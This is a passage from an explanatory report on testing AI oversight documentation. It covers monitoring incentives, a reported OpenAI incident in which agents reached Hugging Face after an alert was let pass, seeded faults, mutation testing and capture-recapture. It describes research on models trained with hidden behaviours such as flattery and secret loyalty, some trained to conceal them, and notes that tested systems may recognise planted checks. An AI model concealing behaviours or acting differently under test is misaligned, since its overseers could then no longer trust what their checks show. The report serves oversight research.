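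Privacy matters more for some telemetry than for the rest. The refund agent's logs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and keeping them longer increases the harm if somebody steals them. The company could remove names before sharing the logs, but a complaint about a lost parcel may still identify the customer. Tests inside an AI company usually contain no customer conversations, so privacy is a weak reason not to monitor them.

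Liability is harder to deal with, because it affects whether the evidence exists at all. OpenAI says outside lawyers were key partners in its response, along with technical experts retained to assist the lawyers, including the security company CrowdStrike. American companies often arrange investigations this way because it lets them argue that the experts' findings are legally confidential. OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason, and it published a long report anyway. A company with more to hide could use the same arrangement and publish nothing.

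It could also avoid looking. Suppose that finding and reporting its own incident would cost a company $5 million in lost business and legal fees, while having someone else expose it would cost $20 million. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone else will find it, not looking costs an average of

0.10 × $20 million = $2 million

The company is $3 million better off if it never reads its logs, and better off still if it doesn't keep them. Reading them would make financial sense only if exposure by others cost the company more than $50 million. A $1 million fine, SB 53's maximum for a single violation, would make little difference. The calculation leaves out the value of stopping the next incident, which may be much larger. It also doesn't predict what every company will do, because Anthropic searched and published even though the organizations it reached hadn't noticed anything.

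A legal duty to keep logs changes this calculation more than a duty to report does. If a company must keep records for six months, deleting them sooner breaks the law whether or not anyone ever discovers an incident. The postponement of the EU's logging rule is therefore a bigger setback than it may appear, though the rule would not have covered tests of unreleased models.

California exempts the incident reports it receives from public-records requests, which should make developers more willing to report incidents and more candid when they do. But Anthropic started its review because of a public announcement by OpenAI. If OpenAI had told only a state office, Anthropic would have learned nothing unless that office had quickly warned other developers. Regulators could publish a short warning within days and keep the detailed report confidential for longer.

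### The fear of box-ticking

Critics worry that these duties will produce little more than completed forms. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn the arguments in AI safety cases into hard standards, because a fixed standard doesn't change with the system and its use as a good safety case does. The same concern applies to templates for monitoring plans and incident reports.

Templates are still useful because regulators can't easily compare reports that describe different things. The European Commission published a draft template for serious incidents along with its guidance. But officials may treat a complete report as proof of good oversight. OpenAI could have filled in a form accurately on 27 June, with the time of the alert, the source of the activity and the decision to let the test continue, and the agents would still have reached Hugging Face two weeks later.

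OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which would have made a difference in June. It could also take a lot of staff time. If the monitors covered 100,000 runs a day and wrongly raised a severe alert on 0.1% of them, staff would get 100 false alarms a day, and spending half an hour on each would take 50 hours. Staff would soon start calling alerts false without checking. To check whether the rule was working, a regulator could ask how many alerts had led to a pause, and then examine a few of those that hadn't.

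## How to test whether a generated document is informative

A regulator can check what a safety document does in practice by examining alerts that didn't lead to a pause. The refund company can similarly test whether its own documents would look different if the agent were unsafe, and whether anyone would act on the difference.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a manager is 80% confident that the agent is safe, and then the monthly report comes out clean. How much the manager's confidence should rise depends on the likelihood ratio:

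P(clean report | safe) / P(clean report | unsafe)

The top is the probability of a clean report if the agent is safe, and the bottom is the probability if it is unsafe. Confidence of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, and Bayes' theorem multiplies those odds by the ratio. The table compares two generators:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean report if the agent is safe | 0.95 | 0.95 |
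| Chance of a clean report if the agent is unsafe | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 9.5 |
| Odds after a clean report | 4.2 to 1 | 38 to 1 |
| Confidence after a clean report | 81% | 97% |
| Confidence after a report of a problem | 67% | 18% |

The two clean reports could be identical. If the ratio is exactly 1, a clean report shouldn't change anyone's mind, and a team that is reassured by it anyway has what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness.

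"Unsafe" has to refer to a specific danger, because one document can have a different ratio for each danger. Suppose it means that the block on repeat refunds has failed and lets through ten a month. The company's indicator stays at three or fewer about 98% of the time if the block works and 1% of the time if it has failed. The ratio is about 95, which would raise the manager's confidence from 80% to 99.7%. But if "unsafe" means that strangers are getting into customers' accounts, the same indicator has a ratio of about 1.

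*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, also recommends comparing these two probabilities. People usually find it easier to estimate how likely an observation would be if a claim were true than how likely the claim is given the observation. The paper advises using "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers in most cases. That is sensible when the numbers would be guesses, but a company can measure some of these probabilities.

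A second clean report may add much less confidence than the first. Suppose Generator B misses 10% of unsafe conditions because it has no rule for them. If one of those conditions is present, the generator will miss it again next month, so the second report adds almost nothing and the manager's confidence should stay near 97%. Multiplying the generator's ratio by itself after two clean months would overstate confidence at 99.7%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a measure that accounts for this by calculating how much confidence new evidence adds beyond what the existing evidence provides.

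### Planting faults

The ratio's denominator is hard to measure because a company seldom knows that its system is unsafe when it writes a report. The company can address this by planting faults or simulated incidents, called seeded faults, and checking whether the documentation reports them.

A tester from outside the team that runs the generator should first choose which problems to plant, such as repeat refunds, refunds above $200 and password resets for the wrong person. The tester can draw these from the risk register, past incidents and defeaters. For each one, the tester writes down what a correct report would contain and when it should appear. A correct report of a repeat refund, for example, might give the order number, both payments and the right severity, and appear within a day.

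The tester then sets up dummy customers whose orders the company pays for itself, so that a planted fault harms nobody. To plant a repeat refund, the tester reopens a chat and asks for the money again, as a customer would. The event must then pass through every step from the instruments to the finished entry. Adding a line directly to the log would be quicker, but it would test only whether the generator recognizes the line, not whether the system would have recorded the event.

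Next, the tester checks the payment system's list to confirm that the second payment went out, because a blocked payment isn't an incident and the generator should leave it out. When the report arrives, the tester compares it with the answer written beforehand. The tester then labels the planted incidents so that they don't inflate the company's real totals.

Testers can easily skip the check that the fault exists. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, so that researchers could test methods of finding them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) later screened 13 of these models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant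 to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. An auditor who reported no hidden behavior in one of the other six might therefore have been correct.

Suppose the refund company plants 50 faults and its generator reports 41 correctly. The rate is 82%, and a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of about 69% to 90%. This rate applies only to the kinds of fault planted, in the proportions planted:

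| Planted fault | Planted | Reported correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat refund | 30 | 30 |
| Refund above $200 | 10 | 9 |
| Password reset for a stranger | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 41 |

The company could have scored much higher by planting only repeat refunds. Managers most need to see the result for password resets, where the rate is 20%, with a range of 6% to 51%.

A generator that reported every order as an incident would find all 50 faults, so the tester also needs harmless dummy orders. Suppose these show that a month without faults produces a clean report 95% of the time. If "unsafe" means one fault drawn from the same mix as the planted faults, an unsafe month looks clean about 18% of the time. The ratio is 0.95/0.18, or 5.3, so a clean report raises confidence that the month was safe from 80% to 95%. Given the uncertainty in the 82% detection rate, the result could be between 92%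 and 97%. The company can also use planted faults to estimate the capture probability it needs to calculate an upper bound from a log with no failures.

### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

Programmers have for decades checked their tests by planting faults in the code. In mutation testing, software makes a small change to a program, such as deleting a line or replacing "more than" with "at least", and runs the tests. If every test still passes, the tests have missed the change. Each altered version is called a mutant.

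Whether this predicts success with real bugs depends on how similar mutants are to real bugs. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 230,000 mutants with 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 73% of the bugs, the study found mutants "coupled" to the bug, which roughly means that a test able to catch the mutants would also catch the bug. Another 10% needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and the remaining 17% had no useful equivalent among mutants. Tests that caught more mutants tended to catch more real bugs, and this relationship was stronger than the one between real bugs caught and the share of the program's code that the tests ran.

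*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found a similar figure at Google. For 70% of 1,502 high-priority bugs, a coupled mutant would have shown developers a gap in their tests when they introduced the bug. Developers who saw more mutants in a file also wrote more tests for it, and later mutants in that file were less likely to survive. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, but it tested and rejected several other explanations. Planting faults may therefore improve the checks as well as measure them.

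The refund company should expect a gap of this kind. Even if its generator reported every planted fault, some real incidents would be unlike any of them. The test result also depends on how the faults are planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI auditor look for hidden behaviors in models, with ten guesses per model. With its best tool, the auditor succeeded 58% of the time overall, and 87% of the time on one group of models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions. The tool helped little with models that had learned from example conversations and had then been trained to conceal the behavior by the tougher of two methods. If every planted refund comes from the same script, the company may be measuring how easily the generator detects that script.

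Planted faults also can't show whether the system was already faulty. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined more than 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. Mutation scores were useful for comparing models when the original code had no bugs. The method didn't apply when the code might already contain the bug, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the existing code, which excludes any test that exposes the bug. If the refund agent has paid some duplicates since launch, and engineers tuned the generator to treat a normal month as clean, the generator may ignore those duplicates even if it reports every planted one that stands out from them.

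Engineers can also apply the method to the generator's own code by disabling its checks one at a time. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, did this to a self-written evidence verifier and found that 75 of its 112 rejection checks could each be disabled without any test failing.

### Planted items at airports and in a crime laboratory

Airport security screeners rarely see a real bomb, so many airports project stored images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags and record how many the screeners notice. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at a European airport noticed 88%. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible error, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on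 top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners may therefore have noticed some of the images because they looked fake.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which tests evidence mainly for the city's police, uses planted cases to check its own analysts' work. Its quality staff invent a suspect, prepare a blood sample or a fingerprint, and submit it through the police property room. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 planted cases between 2015 and 2018, all satisfactorily, and recognized 51 of them as tests. In another 40, examiners knew they were being tested. That leaves 810 unrecognized cases without a failure, so by the rule of three the failure rate is probably below 0.4%. This rate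 is an average across very different kinds of work, and only four of the cases involved audio and video.

In a drug case, "satisfactory" meant only that the analyst identified the expected substance. In one planted case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a checked box asking for fingerprint work and went ahead with the drug analysis, which made the fingerprint work impossible. The laboratory added a third check for such requests. In another, an analyst's copy of a phone's text messages was incomplete, and the laboratory rewrote its instructions. A score of 901 out of 901 would not have shown the need for either change. The refund company should likewise read what its generator wrote about each planted fault, not only count the successes.

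The planted samples were sometimes wrong. An analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated it while preparing it.

### Estimating incidents that nobody recorded

Planted faults cover only what somebody thought to plant. To estimate how many real incidents are missing from the log, the company can compare two lists from different sources. Suppose that in a year telemetry finds 60 incidents, people report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Telemetry found 12 of the 30 incidents that people reported, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all incidents, the total is

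60 / (12/30) = 60 × 30 / 12 = 150

The two lists contain 60 + 30 − 12 = 78 different incidents, so the other 72 are on neither list. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

Twelve matches are few, and the simple formula tends to give too high an answer with small numbers. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a correction known as Chapman's formula:

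(60 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 144

The formula's 95% range is 93 to 196. Even the low end would mean that about 15 incidents escaped both sources.

In *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, Rolland, Garnier and colleagues (2021) used this method at a French university hospital. They used diagnosis codes to pick out 3,715 hospital stays, which specialists then had to review to find 460 cases in which a drug had damaged a patient's kidneys. Doctors and other staff had reported 67 cases to the drug-safety system, 59 of which were among the 460. The estimated total was 521 (range 480 to 563), so about 53 cases were in neither source. The refund company would also need to review its alerts for false alarms. If 15 of the 60 telemetry incidents were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 150 to about 113.

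The company also has to match the lists correctly. If staff mistyped the order number in three reports, the company might count each of those incidents twice. Correcting the order numbers would raise the overlap from 12 to 15 and lower the estimate to 120.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. If staff often file a report because they have seen an alert, there will be extra matches, say 20 instead of 12, and the estimate will fall to 60 × 30 / 20 = 90. This positive dependence makes the total look too small. Negative dependence makes it look too large. If staff don't bother to report incidents that already have an alert, there might be only six matches, and the estimate would rise to 300.

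Positive dependence can arise even if the two sources share no information, because both are more likely to record serious incidents. In the French study, the cases that staff reported were more severe than the rest. If severe cases were also more likely to get the right diagnosis code, the true total was probably above 521.

Nobody can tell from two lists alone how large this problem is. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, quotes a warning that researchers can't directly test the assumption. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because a third is needed to check whether two are related. The refund company could use the bank's records as its third source. Adding more sources wouldn't help with incidents that none of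 them could contain, such as a thief reading a customer's address without leaving a trace.

The two methods work best together. In these examples, the generator reported 82% of planted faults, but telemetry found only 40% of the incidents that people reported. If the dependence isn't severe, the most likely explanation for the gap is that real incidents differ from the planted ones. The 18 incidents that people reported and telemetry missed would be the best source of ideas for the next faults to plant.

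### A record of use

HHS OIG found that US hospitals investigated few of the patient harm events they had captured, and fewer still led to improvements. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured 94 of the events in the review, and the inspectors had enough information about 48 of these. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48, and 11 investigations led to changes. Some of the other 31 may not have needed an investigation, since hospitals said the cause was already known or the harm was an expected complication. But hospitals gave similar reasons for not recording events at all.

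To find out whether its own documents affect decisions, the refund company can keep a record of use. Before the year begins, it sets a threshold for each important indicator, states the decision that follows from crossing it, and names the person who has to make that decision:

| Threshold | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| More than three repeat refunds in a month | Whether to require approval for refunds on reopened orders | The manager who released the agent |
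| Upper estimate of unauthorized refunds passes 40 a month | Whether to keep accepting R-07 | Head of payments |
| Generator reports fewer than 35 of 50 planted faults | Whether to suspend decisions that rely on clean reports | Head of engineering |

The last threshold allows for chance variation. A generator that still catches 82% of the planted faults on average would fall below 35 only about 1% of the time.

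Airports have a stricter version of this rule. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that under EU rules, a screener who misses the minimum score for detecting projected images of weapons must retrain and pass an image test before returning to work. The refund company could also automate some of its decisions, but a manager should be able to consider the circumstances before restricting thousands of customers.

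The record should also include the number of decisions the documents changed. A manager could write down a planned decision before opening the report, such as raising the agent's limit from $200 to $500, and the actual decision afterward. If the report shows that the generator missed eight of ten planted password resets and the manager postpones the increase, that counts as one changed decision. This is a better measure than asking managers at the end of the year whether the reports were useful, because most will politely say yes.

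The number of changed decisions means little without the number of times a threshold was crossed. If there were four crossings in a year and no decision changed, the reports are probably theater. If there were no crossings, the company can plant a fault large enough to cause one and tell the manager it was a drill only after the manager has decided what to do. This would test the whole chain, from the first log line to the person with the authority to restrict the agent. The company shouldn't set a target for changed decisions, though, because managers could easily meet it by making bad plans and then reversing them.

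### Fields for software and fields for people

A generator can fill in a field reliably if the answer is in the telemetry or follows from it by a fixed rule. Other fields need knowledge that the telemetry doesn't contain, or a decision that somebody has to defend:

| Software can fill in | People have to write |
|---|---|
| Times, amounts and software versions | Why the incident happened |
| Event counts, with coverage | Hazards that no alert or rule covers yet |
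| Test results and crossed thresholds | Disagreement with the evidence or the conclusion |
| "No evidence" where data is missing | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, and who accepts it |

Gohar and colleagues divide their defeater card similarly. They expect software to fill in most of the identifying details, such as the number and the date. The card also includes the reasoning, the assumptions behind it, any disagreement between reviewers, and the remaining risk. In one of their examples, a drone's systems for avoiding other aircraft responded late in two of eight test flights. Software could have produced that count from the flight data, but showing why it mattered took an explanation. The safety case relied on several sensors to back one another up, but badly calibrated sensors made one another's errors worse.

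Even a status field can hide a judgment. Software can detect that an engineer has closed a task, but a person has to decide whether the repair dealt with the danger. A model could suggest causes or new hazards for people to consider, provided the document shows which text the model wrote and which text a person has confirmed.

Disagreement is probably the easiest field to lose, since a generator can produce a clear summary without it. Suppose an engineer had objected in December that nobody had tried the refund block on a reopened order. A field for dissent would have shown the manager that objection before the January release. If nobody has anything to add, the field should stay visibly empty, because filling it with "No concerns raised" would suggest that people agreed when they had only said nothing.

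### Cost, gaming and recognition

These tests take money and time. In Houston, supplies for planted blood cases cost almost $29,000 in 2018, though other sections of the laboratory needed very little. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a program needs at least two full-time staff. Software companies can create dummy orders more easily, with a script, but reading the results still takes time. At Google, only 15% of mutants were originally worth a developer's attention. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), feedback from more than 20,000 developers helped raise that to 89%.

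The precision of the result depends mainly on the number of planted cases, not their share of the total, so the refund company doesn't need to match Houston's 5% target, which would mean planting 15,000 tasks a month. Fifty planted cases give a range about 21 percentage points wide, and 200 would narrow it to about 11. If the company can plant only a few, it should use them where a false clean report would do the most harm, such as before it raises the agent's refund limit.

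Engineers who know which faults the tester will plant can write a rule for those faults, and the generator will then score 100% without getting better at anything else. To prevent this, the company could give engineers one set of faults to practice on and keep another set secret for scoring. The tester shouldn't report to the team that built the generator. Houston's quality staff, for instance, report directly to the laboratory's executives. An outside assessor should also be able to see how the company chose the faults and scored the results, much as FedRAMP's pilot required assessors to examine the checking process itself.

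A more serious problem is that analysts can recognize a test. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which can inflate their accuracy. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories had more false alarms and more misses on disguised samples than on announced ones. Houston's analysts identified some planted cases because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. One examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it.

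The laboratory responded by giving analysts a coffee-shop gift card for identifying a planted case and explaining how they knew. Analysts lose $1 for a wrong guess. The quality staff then correct whatever revealed that the case was planted. But the reward encourages analysts to look for planted cases, which could distract them from the evidence.

The refund company could ask its reviewers to flag suspected plants in the same way, and recalculate its results without them. If reviewers recognized ten of the 50 planted faults and reported all ten, the rate for the rest would be 31 out of 40, or 78%. A language model can't explain a hunch as reliably as an analyst can, so the tester would have to look for clues a model might use, such as customer names containing "test" or orders that always arrive at midnight. Comparing results for plants with and without each clue would show whether it mattered.

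### Reviewers with and without generated documents

The most direct test is to give some reviewers a generated document and others only the underlying records, then compare how many dangers each group finds. None of the studies discussed here ran this test with human reviewers.

In the closest comparison, the reviewer is an AI model. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI auditor summaries of 50 conversations that another automated tool had held with each model and judged most concerning. The auditor identified the model's hidden behavior in 30.9% of attempts with the summaries, compared with 35.5% when it questioned the model without them. The effect varied widely by behavior. For models that defer too readily to users, the summaries raised successes from 17 to 41 out of 64, but for models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, they lowered successes from 60 to 37. The researchers also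 found that some tools produced accurate evidence that the auditor didn't use, either because it seldom consulted the tool or because it couldn't pick out what mattered.

People may respond differently, but the refund company could run a similar trial. It would prepare monthly records, plant a known fault in some of them, and randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the generated report for the same length of time. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% of faults found, it would need about 90 faulty cases in each group. The months without a fault are just as important, because a report that helps reviewers find more faults might also lead them to suspend refunds when nothing is wrong.
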